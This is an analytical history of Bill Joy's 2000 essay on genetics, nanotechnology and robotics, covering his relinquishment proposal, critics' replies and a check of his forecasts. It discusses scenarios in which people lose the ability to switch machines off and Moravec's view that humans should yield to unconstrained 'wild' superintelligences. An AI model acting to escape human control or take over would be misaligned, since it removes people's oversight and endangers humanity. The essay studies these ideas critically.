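Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy thought it understated the dangers, and one quoted passage troubled him most. Its author supposed that machines could do everything better than people, and considered two cases. In the first, people let the machines make all the decisions, without anyone seizing power or deliberately handing it over. Because machines get better results, people leave more and more to them, until society is too complicated for people to run and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". In the second, a small elite keeps control of the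 machines and no longer needs anyone else's labour. It may exterminate the rest of humanity, reduce the birth rate until they die out, or look after them kindly and give them hobbies, as if they were domestic animals.

In his argument about the off switch, Wiener feared that people would discover too late that a machine was going wrong. In the first case here, they may discover it in time but depend on the machine too much to stop it.

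Readers of Kurzweil's book learned only on turning the page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people over 17 years. One bomb had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy had felt that he might easily be next. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning of this passage. He began handing the book to friends and watching their faces as they found out who had written the passage. This fairly tested whether they could judge an argument apart from its author, but it also made Joy easy for critics to attack. According to The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, seized on the quotation, although most of the essay was about other things.

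### Moravec's "mind children"

At about the same time, Joy read *Robot* by Hans Moravec, a founder of Carnegie Mellon University's large robotics research programme. Joy quoted a passage in which Moravec compared humans to the marsupials of South America. After the isthmus of Panama joined the two continents, placental mammals from the north, with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems, wiped out nearly all of the marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec thought that superior robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Competing robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. He thought governments could prevent this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output and supporting people in style.

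The mechanism requires no malice and no accident. Nor does anyone have to misuse a robot, because ordinary competition is enough.

The prospect did not much trouble Moravec. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his own synopsis, he called future machines "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form". He thought that humans should give these heirs every advantage and then "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Before that, people could arrange a comfortable retirement by inducing "tame" superintelligences to protect and support them for a time. The future would belong to the "wild" ones that no human constrained. The Futurist (1999) reported his suggestion that humans might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or like pets. Moravec spent his working life on robots, expected them to displace humanity, and saw this as a reason to proceed. He worked more directly on the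 dangerous technology than Joy did, but was not ambivalent about it.

Joy and Moravec disagreed less about what would happen than about whether to see it as extinction or inheritance. Joy wrote that the robots would be "in no sense" our children. He didn't think copying human minds into machines would help, because the result would probably not be human in any sense we understand. Moravec's comparison with parents and children seems to assume what he needed to show. Parents can accept that their children will outlive them partly because they have some idea of what the children care about. Moravec recommended bowing out in favour of wild intelligences even though he admitted that the available tools for predicting what they would do were totally inadequate.

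Joy flew to Los Angeles to discuss it over dinner with Danny Hillis, co-founder of a supercomputer company, whose judgement in such matters he trusted more than anyone's. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This is probably true, but it is not very reassuring, because Kaczynski's first case also describes gradual changes that people get used to.

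None of these ideas was entirely new to Joy. He had read the main book on nanotechnology, Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, in the 1980s, and had said at a conference in 1989 that scientists couldn't just do science without worrying about the ethics. He then stopped worrying, because physicists persuaded him that nanotechnology wouldn't work soon, if it worked at all. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronic circuits made of single molecules had become practical. Joy reread Drexler and was dismayed at how little he had remembered of the long section on dangers. Kurzweil and Moravec had given him a reason to be afraid, and Hasslacher's news suggested that what he feared would happen within his lifetime.

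### Why these technologies seemed worse than the bomb

The essay digresses into Joy's childhood, his grandmother's views on antibiotics and the ethics of the Dalai Lama, but its argument is fairly tight. It starts with Joy's claim that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he called GNR, differed in several ways from the twentieth century's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of mass destruction.

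The first difference is that GNR technologies can copy themselves. An engineered virus, a microscopic machine or a robot might make more of its kind, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and knew that messages multiplying out of control could, at worst, bring down a machine or a network. He thought copying in the physical world could do far greater damage.

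The second is that they need little besides knowledge. An atomic bomb required uranium or plutonium, which hardly anybody could get, and information that governments kept secret. Chemical and biological weapons programmes also tended to be large. Joy expected GNR to need neither rare materials nor large facilities, so that a small group or even one person could cause a catastrophe, by accident or on purpose. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". His example came from Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, which he had read almost twenty years earlier. In it a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is senselessly killed, and takes revenge by making and releasing a new disease. Joy thought we were lucky that Kaczynski had been a mathematician rather than a molecular biologist.

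Nanotechnology provided the most extreme case. Drexler had imagined "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that would build products atom by atom and might make almost anything cheaply, including copies of themselves. He warned that artificial "bacteria" of this kind, tough and able to eat anything, could outcompete real ones, blow about like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Enthusiasts called this the gray goo problem. The replicators need not be gray or gooey, but the name emphasized that they could outcompete living things without having any value. Joy thought a simple laboratory accident could start such a disaster. In 2004 Drexler said he wished he had never used the term "gray goo".

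Third, companies rather than armies were developing the new technologies. Governments had built nuclear weapons in their own laboratories and could, in principle, stop. A company that gave up a line of research would lose money to its competitors, and Joy noted that there was "no profit in publicizing the dangers". He saw one advantage over 1945, in that no implacable enemy was forcing the pace. But he wrote that habit, desire, the economic system and the competitive need to know were forcing it instead, and it isn't obvious that these are easier to defeat than an enemy. Nobody can observe the end of a competitive need to know in the way that Rotblat could see that Germany no longer had a bomb project.

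Joy also thought that progress would come in small, sensible steps, such as a better treatment for a disease or a slightly cleverer machine, and that no single step would look like the one to refuse. The atomic scientists had faced one large and difficult last step, the Trinity test, but Joy feared that the last step to uncontrolled replication could come without much warning, as the news of the first cloned mammal had.

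These premises fit genetics best of the three technologies, because viruses already replicate and a competent biologist needs far less equipment than a bomb-maker does. In 2000 they fitted nanotechnology only in theory, because nobody had built an assembler or knew how to. They fit robotics worst. A robot that copies itself needs metals, chips and electricity, and an angry individual does not have the mines, factories and power stations to supply them. Joy wrote that once an intelligent robot existed it would be "only a small step" to a robot species, but he did not explain how the robots would manufacture more of themselves.

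Joy's worry about robots came from Moravec, who expected them to displace people by being better at everything. This worry does not depend on small groups or secret knowledge. The essay therefore makes two arguments. In one, an individual or a small group releases something terrible, and in the other, successful companies sell robots that replace people. A policy that prevented the first might do nothing to prevent the second.

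Joy cited other people's estimates of humanity's chances and gave none of his own. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through" and added that people had always accused him of optimism. Joy also reported a revised calculation that put the chance of the Trinity test setting fire to the atmosphere at three in a million, about a hundred-thousandth of Leslie's figure. The physicists were calculating the chance of one specific reaction, while Leslie was making a judgement about everything that might go wrong, so the two numbers are alike mainly in that people could use either to decide whether to go ahead.

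### Escape and shields

Before he turned to relinquishment, Joy considered whether people could escape the danger he described or defend themselves against it. Some serious people, he wrote, already proposed to colonise the galaxy with von Neumann probes, spacecraft that would travel from star to star and build copies of themselves on the way. He asked who would take responsibility for the people left behind, which would be most of us, and whether the colonists would take their problems with them. They would if they travelled this way, because a von Neumann probe is itself a self-replicating robot.

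The other idea was to build shields. Joy recalled the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to protect the United States from Soviet missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke had thought that a local defence might, at vast expense, stop all but a few percent of the missiles, but that a shield over the whole country was nonsense. A shield against replicators would have to be even more effective, since a single one that got through could copy itself.

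Drexler had proposed a shield against gray goo, an immune system for the biosphere made of nanomachines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy answered that immune systems sometimes attack the body they protect, and that nothing could guarantee that a shield powerful enough to police all life on Earth would not do the same. This is a good reply to Drexler, but Joy then extended it to genetic engineering and robotics in two sentences, claiming that shields against them could not be ready in time and would have side effects as dangerous as the original threat. A vaccine is a kind of shield, and hardly anyone thinks the smallpox vaccine is as dangerous as smallpox. The claim is therefore weakest for genetic engineering, the technology to which the rest of his argument applies best.

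Joy ruled out flight and defence and concluded that the only realistic alternative was relinquishment, which meant holding back technologies that were too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". This conclusion follows only if there are no other choices, and his critics soon suggested some. Joy did not want to give up all of genetics, and he thought that golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if developed carefully. But he never listed the experiments or kinds of knowledge he would forbid. McCarthy had asked Weizenbaum how a graduate student could know whether his project was obscene, and a robotics student in 2000 could have asked Joy much the same question.

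### How to check that everyone has stopped

Joy's main precedent was the United States' unilateral and unconditional decision to stop developing biological weapons. He explained that creating such weapons would take enormous effort, but others could then easily copy them, and they might fall into the hands of hostile states or terrorists. A country that pioneered them would therefore be creating threats to itself. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 followed the American decision.

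This part of Joy's case offers an answer to the replacement argument, which Wiener had largely accepted. If inventing something is hard and copying it is easy, the leader in a field can slow everyone behind it by stopping. The answer works best for weapons that have no other use. A company that declines to make a profitable robot avoids the danger but also gives up the profit, and a rival with similar skills may be only a few months behind.

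Joy knew that verification would be difficult, in proportion to how hard it is to tell forbidden activities from legitimate ones. In 1945 the two were fairly easy to separate because nuclear explosions are conspicuous, radioactivity is easy to measure, and the military work could stay in a few national laboratories. GNR research can't be separated this way because the same techniques may produce a medicine or a plague, and the same company may be capable of both.

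He therefore wanted several things together:

- an inspection regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as laboratories;
- new forms of protection for intellectual property, so that companies could open their work to inspectors without losing it to competitors;
- a strong code of ethics for scientists and engineers, resembling the Hippocratic oath;
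- the courage to blow the whistle on violations, even at high personal cost.

The last two would put into practice an appeal by Hans Bethe, one of the most senior surviving physicists of the Manhattan Project, for all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. They also best suit a danger that consists of knowledge, because inspectors can find equipment such as centrifuges but not ideas, and the people most likely to know what a laboratory is doing are those who work there. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom that all this would involve.

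The Register found the inspections impractical but liked the suggestion about intellectual property. Joy's precedent, the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons, was also weaker than he made it look. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, but they look for substances and equipment. If knowledge alone is enough for mass destruction, as Joy claimed, then most of what he wanted to control would be information that could be stored on a disk.

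### A million times more powerful by 2030

Joy designed processors, so he had more authority on computer hardware than on viruses or assemblers. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, had held for decades, but until 1999 he thought it might run into physical limits around 2010. Because of molecular electronics, he now expected progress to continue for another 30 years. By 2030, people could then build machines in quantity that were a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought this would be enough for what Kurzweil and Moravec had in mind.

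A million is about 2 to the power of 20, so the forecast requires 20 doublings, or one every 18 months over 30 years. With a doubling every year instead, the millionfold gain would arrive in 2020, and with one every two years, it would arrive in 2040.

The figure of a million matches an estimate by Moravec in his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because it was unusually well understood and he had long experience of programming robots to see. The retina detects edges or movement in about a million small regions of the image, about ten times a second in each. A computer needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry, and multiplying and rounding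 up gives 100 trillion instructions per second for a whole brain. A typical personal computer was at least a million times too slow. The best desktop machines, which by Moravec's count managed a billion instructions per second, were only a hundred thousand times too slow.

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power depends on a large extrapolation from the retina to the rest of the brain. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, conceded that the estimate allows each neuron only about 1,000 instructions per second, which is probably too few to simulate it. He assumed instead that very efficient programs would imitate what thousands of neurons do together. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called the calculation "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges", and expected computers to match the brain's power in two or three decades.

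Since 2030 is only four years away, we can already check Joy's forecast. In August 1999 Apple introduced its Power Mac G4 as the first personal computer to exceed a billion calculations per second (Apple, 1999). The two-processor models it announced the following July reached up to 7 billion (Apple, 2000). In October 2025 NVIDIA began shipping the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI developers, with an advertised speed of a petaflop, or a million billion calculations per second (NVIDIA, 2025).

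The advertised speed isn't directly comparable with Apple's, because it applies to FP4 arithmetic with sparsity (Notebookcheck, 2025). FP4 numbers are four bits long, whereas the Power Mac's fast unit handled 32-bit numbers. Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero, which doubles the advertised speed. A crude correction divides by two for the sparsity and by eight for the shorter numbers.

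| Starting point | Speed assumed for the 2025 machine | Gain | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Mac, August 1999 (1 billion per second) | 1,000 trillion per second, as advertised | 1,000,000 times | about 16 months |
| Power Mac, July 2000 (7 billion per second) | 1,000 trillion per second, as advertised | 143,000 times | about 18 months |
| Power Mac, July 2000 (7 billion per second) | 62.5 trillion per second, corrected | 8,900 times | about 23 months |

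The second row compares one manufacturer's maximum with another's, and by that measure progress has matched Joy's forecast almost exactly. In the third row progress is well behind his forecast, and the millionfold gain would not come until about 2038. Which row is fairer depends on the purpose. Four-bit numbers would be useless for most scientific calculation, but they are often good enough for running AI models, and Joy was interested in thinking machines.

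Price makes a modest difference. The DGX Spark cost $3,999 (Notebookcheck), while the cheapest Power Mac G4 cost $1,599 in February 2000 (Apple, 2000). The DGX Spark was not exceptionally fast for its time, since some graphics cards for ordinary desktop computers matched or beat it in tests.

Joy's number has proved fairly accurate, but his reason for it has not. He expected molecular electronics to mature quickly and become enormously lucrative by 2010. In 2026 manufacturers still print transistors on silicon, and much of the gain has come from specialised chips that do many simple calculations at once.

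Joy's forecast for nanotechnology failed. In 2000 he thought the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible was "quite likely within the next 20 years", but nobody has built a general-purpose assembler or anything that could turn into gray goo. This was his most frightening scenario, and the one for which he relied most on other people's claims.

Joy's prediction about intelligent robots is harder to assess. He wrote that advances in computing power seemed to make one possible by 2030. Moravec recognised that power alone doesn't make a mind. He pointed out that if his assumption was wrong, people would one day find some human or animal skill that computers could not manage even with enough speed. The Register was far more sceptical in 2000, doubting that a robotic world was possible in our lifetimes and wondering whether someone might eventually prove that a machine cannot be more intelligent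 than its inventor. There was already some evidence against the second suggestion, since Samuel had lost to his own checkers program some forty years before.

As of 2026, AI programs have made the sceptics' position look much weaker than Joy's, but the machines didn't arrive in the order Moravec expected. He thought robots with lizard-like minds would be doing almost any simple chore by about 2010, followed by mouselike and then monkeylike robots, and that abstract reasoning would come last. Programs that write essays and computer code, which run mostly in data centres and have no bodies, came before a robot that can tidy an ordinary house. Joy thought it was only a small step from intelligent robots to ones that could manufacture improved copies of themselves without human help, but no such self-copying robots exist.

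### What Joy asked of himself

Joy wrote about programming with love. He described staying up all night at Berkeley to write code "that argued so strongly to be written", and compared it to Michelangelo freeing a statue from the stone. This sounds much like Oppenheimer's comments on technically sweet problems. But in all his years of designing software and processors, Joy had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine.

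Joy now thought he might be making tools for building "the technology that may replace our species", and he felt "very uncomfortable" about it. His work was more closely connected to such technology than he mentioned. Moravec described an experimental vehicle that had crossed the United States in 1995, steering itself more than 95 percent of the way. Its navigation system ran on a laptop with a microprocessor by Sun Microsystems, the company Joy had co-founded.

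Near the end of the essay, Joy wrote that he was trying to make software more reliable, which he had always believed made the world safer and better. If he came to believe the opposite, he would be "morally obligated to stop", and he could now imagine that such a day might come. He felt responsible for work he might yet do rather than for what he had already done, so he was ambivalent but did not express regret. For the time being he took the second of the five courses, to carry on and warn. He had raised the subject at two Aspen Institute events and proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take it up alongside its work with Pugwash.

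One could argue from Joy's premises that he should already have given up his own work. He believed that fast computers would make it possible to build machines that might replace humanity, and that people should give up technologies that are too dangerous. Joy had helped make computers faster.

The argument is too hasty. Joy wanted to relinquish only the dangerous parts of GNR, and a processor that runs hospitals and banks is not obviously one of them. Reliable software also prevents accidents of the sort he feared. Joy believed that the big advances in computing came from physicists rather than computer designers, so he could have argued that his departure would hardly matter. He did not use this excuse, and could not easily have done so, because an oath for scientists would achieve little if each of them could plead that someone else mattered more.

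Joy's own account poses a bigger problem for him than he admitted. He said intelligent machines had always seemed far off to him because computers showed no ability to think and because hardware and software were so fragile. Making software reliable would remove one of these two obstacles. His long struggle with unreliable programs had also convinced him that the robotic future would probably turn out worse than its enthusiasts imagined. Better software might therefore make that future safer but also bring it closer, and Joy never weighed these effects against each other.

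Joy also applied a stricter standard to the world than to himself. He thought humanity should proceed with great caution if extinction was even possible, but he would stop his own work only once he believed he was doing harm. If the mere possibility of extinction is enough to restrict a biologist, it ought to be some reason for restraint by a man who designs processors and expects them to make human-level machines possible within 30 years.

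Joy's argument did not necessarily require him to resign in April 2000. He had argued for limits that everyone would accept together, and a person can favour a general rule without having to follow it alone. But his model for relinquishment was a country that had stopped alone and without conditions. He also limited his promise to software, although his forecast depended on faster hardware, and he did not say what would make him stop designing processors.

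## The replies to Joy and what he did afterwards

Newspapers picked up Joy's essay as soon as *Wired* reached the shops. Markoff (2000), reporting on 13 March, called him an "unlikely prophet" and explained that this familiar kind of warning was news because it had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Nathan Myhrvold, a physicist on leave from his job as Microsoft's chief technology officer, was not impressed. He said that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology, and that they usually claimed the next generation of it was really different. Joy did make that claim, but Myhrvold did not say which of the differences Joy described were imaginary.

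Joy did more harm to his own case in the same report. In a telephone interview, he said he doubted that anyone could restrain commercial development, which relinquishment would have required. He had also just written a more cheerful cover story for *Fortune*, "Digital Wonders". He explained that it dealt with short-term issues in the computer industry, while the *Wired* essay dealt with long-term forces that would be harder to control.

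Other technologists replied at length over the following year. Nearly all rejected relinquishment, but some thought the dangers Joy described were real, while others thought he had mistaken speculation for a forecast.

### Fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil had given Joy the book that first alarmed him, and he agreed with much of Joy's diagnosis. Kurzweil (2000) wrote in *Promise and Peril* that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies Joy feared were impossible. He believed that these sceptics assumed progress would continue at its current pace. He thought the pace was doubling about every ten years, so the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000.

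The sum assumes that the speed of progress doubles every decade. If each decade counts at the speed it reaches by its end, the first is worth 20 years at the starting speed, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. If the speed rises smoothly instead, the total is just under 15,000. The bigger problem is that nobody has a unit for progress in general, so it's hard to say what is doubling.

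Kurzweil objected that Joy wanted to give up too much. He argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology as if it were a single project, because miniaturisation in every branch of technology was leading to it. A ban, he said, would stop responsible researchers and drive the work underground, where people such as terrorists would have a monopoly on the expertise. He also quoted an observer who thought people could not keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, since modern medicine depends on chemistry, physics, computer science and much else. He then revealed, as he had in his book, that the observer was Kaczynski. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he went further and argued that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop progress on all these fronts.

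His alternative was "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up particular designs while continuing to work in the field. For example, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, proposed a guideline that nanotechnologists should not build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment.

Kurzweil also proposed a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions. Under the "broadcast architecture" of Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, a machine would not hold a complete plan of itself. It would have to get the plan from a secure central server to make a copy, so whoever ran the server could stop the copying by withholding the plan. Living cells can't work this way because they carry their instructions as DNA, but Kurzweil hoped that engineers would eventually replace the DNA. He also wanted oversight by regulators, defences against specific threats, and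 computer-assisted surveillance by the police.

He used the computer virus as a test case, a self-replicating program that had not existed a few decades earlier. He estimated that the harm from viruses was much less than 0.1% of the benefit from computers and networks. He conceded that computer viruses rarely kill anyone but thought this strengthened his argument, since people would respond far more intensely to replicators that killed people.

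Joy gave a partial answer three years later. In a *Wired* interview, *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss, 2003), he said that people were just lucky nobody had yet sent round a virus that erased their disks. People can at least restore an erased disk from a backup, but with a lethal pathogen, an intense response may come after most of the damage.

The broadcast architecture would do a lot to prevent accidents but very little to stop deliberate attacks, because a terrorist would not build a weapon that needed permission from somebody else's server. Kurzweil's argument that bans drive malicious work underground also applies to a narrow ban. But few honest people have any reason to break a narrow ban, because a company can make medicines without releasing free-living replicators. It could not legally make those medicines if the whole field were banned.

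The charge of totalitarianism partly applies to Joy, who wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale. By 2003, though, he was using the same charge to argue for limits on technology. He opposed centralised surveillance and wanted scientists to police themselves. He feared that governments would build a police state to protect people from terrorists, and told Reiss that people might have to give up some of the power of high technology to keep their civil liberties. Kurzweil's own plan included police surveillance, which gives Joy's argument some support.

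Kurzweil's and Joy's views were closer than their reputations suggested. Kurzweil accepted relinquishment "at the right level", but because Joy did not list what he would forbid, Kurzweil could easily treat him as an opponent of entire fields.

### Who would be left in the field

Max More, a philosopher at the Extropy Institute, a think tank that hoped to improve human beings through technology, drew a harsher conclusion. He argued in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies with such large medical and military benefits. Relinquishment would therefore always be partial, and the people who complied would be those least likely to do harm. Even Kurzweil's fine-grained rules would bind only people who chose to follow them. More concluded that open societies should develop the dangerous technologies faster, so that they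 would have defences before anyone attacked them.

In the replacement argument, Wiener had assumed that refusing a job would merely hand it to somebody else. Max More thought refusal would make matters worse, because the careful people would also give up the means of protecting everyone. His argument is strong wherever attack and defence draw on the same knowledge, as they do with vaccines.

Joy could answer with his point that biological weapons are hard to invent but easy to copy. If this is true of a technology, an open society that races to develop it also does the hardest part of its enemies' work, because open societies publish their research. More's plan succeeds only if responsible researchers can use their lead to build defences before the knowledge spreads, while Joy's requires that irresponsible researchers be unable to develop the technology by themselves. Neither man went through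 the technologies to see which condition each one met.

More also argued that people had failed to contain nuclear weapons. But eighty years after Hiroshima only nine countries have them, fewer than many people expected in the 1960s. Abstention by most countries and a good deal of pressure on the others seem to have helped limit the spread, though abstention was never complete.

More's moral argument began from Pascal's Wager, in which a small sacrifice protects against an infinite loss. He accused Joy of biasing the comparison in the same way by ignoring the harm relinquishment would do, including leaving billions of people to suffer from curable diseases. He even called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity". His complaint about this harm is fair. He also said he found "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate", and that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved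 humanity's chances.

Most readers would probably stop agreeing with him here. People can risk their own lives to transcend their limits, but extinction would also kill everyone who had declined to take that risk, and it would end the search for cures.

More scolded Joy for not doing his reading, but he was careless himself. He wrote that Moravec took part in the conversation that set off Joy's fears, but it was Searle. He also claimed that Joy never discussed Kurzweil's idea that people would gradually merge with machines, when Joy had discussed and rejected it.

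### Home reactors and sterile seeds

Kurzweil and More both thought these technologies were coming whether people liked it or not. John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, disagreed. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they wrote that Joy could see a juggernaut clearly but couldn't see any controls, because he looked at technology in isolation. They compared him to the forecasters who had once promised a nuclear power plant in every home.

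In their longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) quoted R. M. Langer, a Caltech physicist who predicted in 1940 that uranium plants the size of a typewriter would power cars, although families would prefer nuclear rockets for most journeys. In 1974 experts still expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but there were around 100. Protesters, worried neighbours, regulators, rival energy producers and technical problems had all hindered expansion.

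Genetically modified crops were a newer example, and closer to Joy's concerns. In the late 1990s the industry seemed unstoppable. Then Monsanto suspended research on sterile seeds, protesters in India attacked companies selling engineered seeds, and European regulators put up obstacles. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified corn called StarLink, and Brown and Duguid reported that the corn's spread into other crops was costing the company hundreds of millions.

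Brown and Duguid also used the example of Thomas Malthus, the economist who worried about human population growth. Malthus assumed that population doubles every 25 years while food production grows by a fixed amount. Over 200 years, population would then grow 256-fold and food production only ninefold. World population actually grew about sixfold, and farming kept up. Brown and Duguid called such forecasts "self-unfulfilling prophecies" because a society that hears a warning can act on it, and they were grateful to Joy for his. But they added in 2001 that exaggeration could also do harm. Malthus's figures had helped justify the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century, and inflated fears might now make civil liberties look like a luxury.

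Joy could reply that every restraint Brown and Duguid list works on organisations that need permission, investors or customers. Neighbours can block a reactor and shoppers can refuse to buy corn, but neither kind of pressure would stop someone from releasing a virus. Brown and Duguid therefore had a good answer to his fear that successful companies would sell robots that replace people, but a much weaker one to his fear that a lone individual with a laboratory would set out to kill.

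The nuclear example is also less comforting than they made it seem. Society greatly slowed the growth of civilian nuclear power, but the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew to about 70,000 by the mid-1980s.

American farmers now plant genetically modified varieties on more than 90% of their corn and soybean land, while European farmers grow hardly any. This supports the claim that societies redirect technologies, but not the view of an expert Brown and Duguid quoted in 2001 that food biotechnology was dead.

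They argued that no organism or machine copies itself without a suitable environment. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of reproducing, and people, unlike seaweeds facing an invading seaweed, can organise against it. Natural viruses may be under some pressure to spare their hosts, but a person who designs a virus to kill need not care whether it lasts. Their point about scale is stronger. They granted that new technologies might do terrible harm, and doubted only that the harm would extend to society as a whole. Joy moved quickly from a plague to extinction, but a plague that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophe and still leave most people alive.

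Brown and Duguid found robots the easiest threat to dismiss. They cited a conference at MIT called Humanoids 2000, where experts collectively rated the possibility that robots would "eventually displace human beings" at zero on a scale from zero to five. They added that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the learning ability or linguistic competence of a five-year-old. This was a reasonable description of 2001, but programs now converse far better than any five-year-old. The poll was weak evidence even then. The experts knew a great deal about existing robots, which could barely walk, but the question covered the indefinite future, and a rating of zero allowed no chance that they were wrong.

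### "If you move your arms faster"

Michael Dertouzos, the head of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, doubted Joy's premise about intelligence. In his MIT Technology Review column *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), he argued that chips do not necessarily get smarter as they get faster, any more than people get smarter by moving their arms faster. He saw nothing on the research horizon that would lead to real intelligence, and he wanted to wait for evidence that the danger was "supported by more than our imagination".

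Dertouzos also thought that nobody can foresee how a technology will be used. His colleagues built time-shared computers in 1963 to spread the cost of a $2 million processor, and the Defense Department's research agency built the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, to avoid buying expensive machines for its contractors. Both succeeded because they let people share information. Dertouzos wrote that we can't agree even in hindsight whether cars were a good idea, yet Joy wanted to judge inventions in advance.

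Kurzweil (2001) defended Joy against this in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. He observed that replication doesn't require intelligence, since computer viruses are stupid and still copy themselves. He argued that people can see the danger of every college laboratory being able to make a new pathogen without anticipating every use of biotechnology. He also claimed that machines were already getting smarter, and described speaking English to a German speaker through a program that translated as he talked.

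Dertouzos replied in the same exchange that his own laboratory's speech systems worked only on restricted subjects, such as the weather or airline bookings, and that calling them intelligent distorted the word. He said that nobody knew whether machine intelligence was possible, and that people who presented it to the public as inevitable, or even likely, were stating a belief.

This position was more careful than the quip about arms, and a good one for 2000, but Dertouzos was wrong about what was on the horizon. Researchers had already published the basic method for training today's neural networks in the 1980s. It worked only moderately well for years, and a lack of computing power was one of the main reasons. Dertouzos was right that speed alone did not make machines smarter, but faster computers made this method powerful.

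Dertouzos's argument that nobody can foresee a technology's consequences helps Joy about as much as it hurts him, because it also means nobody can foresee that the technology will be safe. Dertouzos advised people to stay vigilant and stop when danger was imminent, but that takes some foresight, and with a self-replicating danger there may be little time between the first good evidence and the harm. He was confident partly because he thought that the ratio of good to evil people stays roughly constant and that the ratio of good to evil uses follows it. Joy could have accepted both claims, since he was worried about how much harm one evil person could do.

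### A treaty without inspectors

Joy's critics said surprisingly little about his best precedent, the American abandonment of biological weapons. President Nixon ended the offensive programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975. The treaty has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

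The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed weapons on a vast scale and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments understood the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

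This weakens Joy's hope that a leader can slow a race by stopping first, because the United States stopped and the Soviet Union, its main rival, sped up. Some Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections nobody could prove them wrong. The United States could also easily spare what it gave up because it had nuclear weapons, whereas a company that relinquished a profitable robot would have no such substitute.

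Another weakness of the precedent, more directly relevant to Joy's proposal, is that the convention bans weapons but permits work on the same germs for protective and peaceful purposes. Biologists went on studying anthrax. Because the treaty did not limit the pursuit of knowledge, it is an example of fine-grained relinquishment and supports Kurzweil's position better than Joy's.

Some of Joy's argument holds up. The Soviet programme came to light largely through people who had worked in it, which supports his emphasis on whistleblowers over inspectors. Negotiators worked from 1995 on a protocol that would have given the convention a system of inspections, but in July 2001 the United States rejected their draft, partly because it would put confidential business information at risk. Joy had been right to warn a year earlier that inspection would have to overcome this problem. The convention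 also allows other states to accuse a state that cheats of breaking a rule, which may be worth having but is much less than safety from extinction.

### From Stanford to Asilomar

The essay kept Joy busy through 2000, and CNN interviewed him. On 1 April the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a public debate at Stanford on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100, with Joy, Kurzweil, Moravec and Merkle among the speakers. Karin rejected most of Joy's analysis but thought he had begun an invaluable discussion. He asked why Joy named only three technologies when computing, the field both men knew best, already raised hard questions. His example was that vets were implanting identity chips in pets, and he predicted that somebody would soon suggest doing it to small children. Karin wrote that engineers who left such matters to ethicists and politicians would "deserve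 what we get".

Interest faded after that. In *Wired*'s fifteenth-anniversary issue in 2008, Lucas Graves looked back at the essay and reported that the three technologies had not come far enough to make Joy's scenario possible.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, took up the subject in the same year. Its president, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, asked a panel to consider the long-term future of AI, and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. The two dozen or so members were mostly prominent AI researchers, among them Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun.

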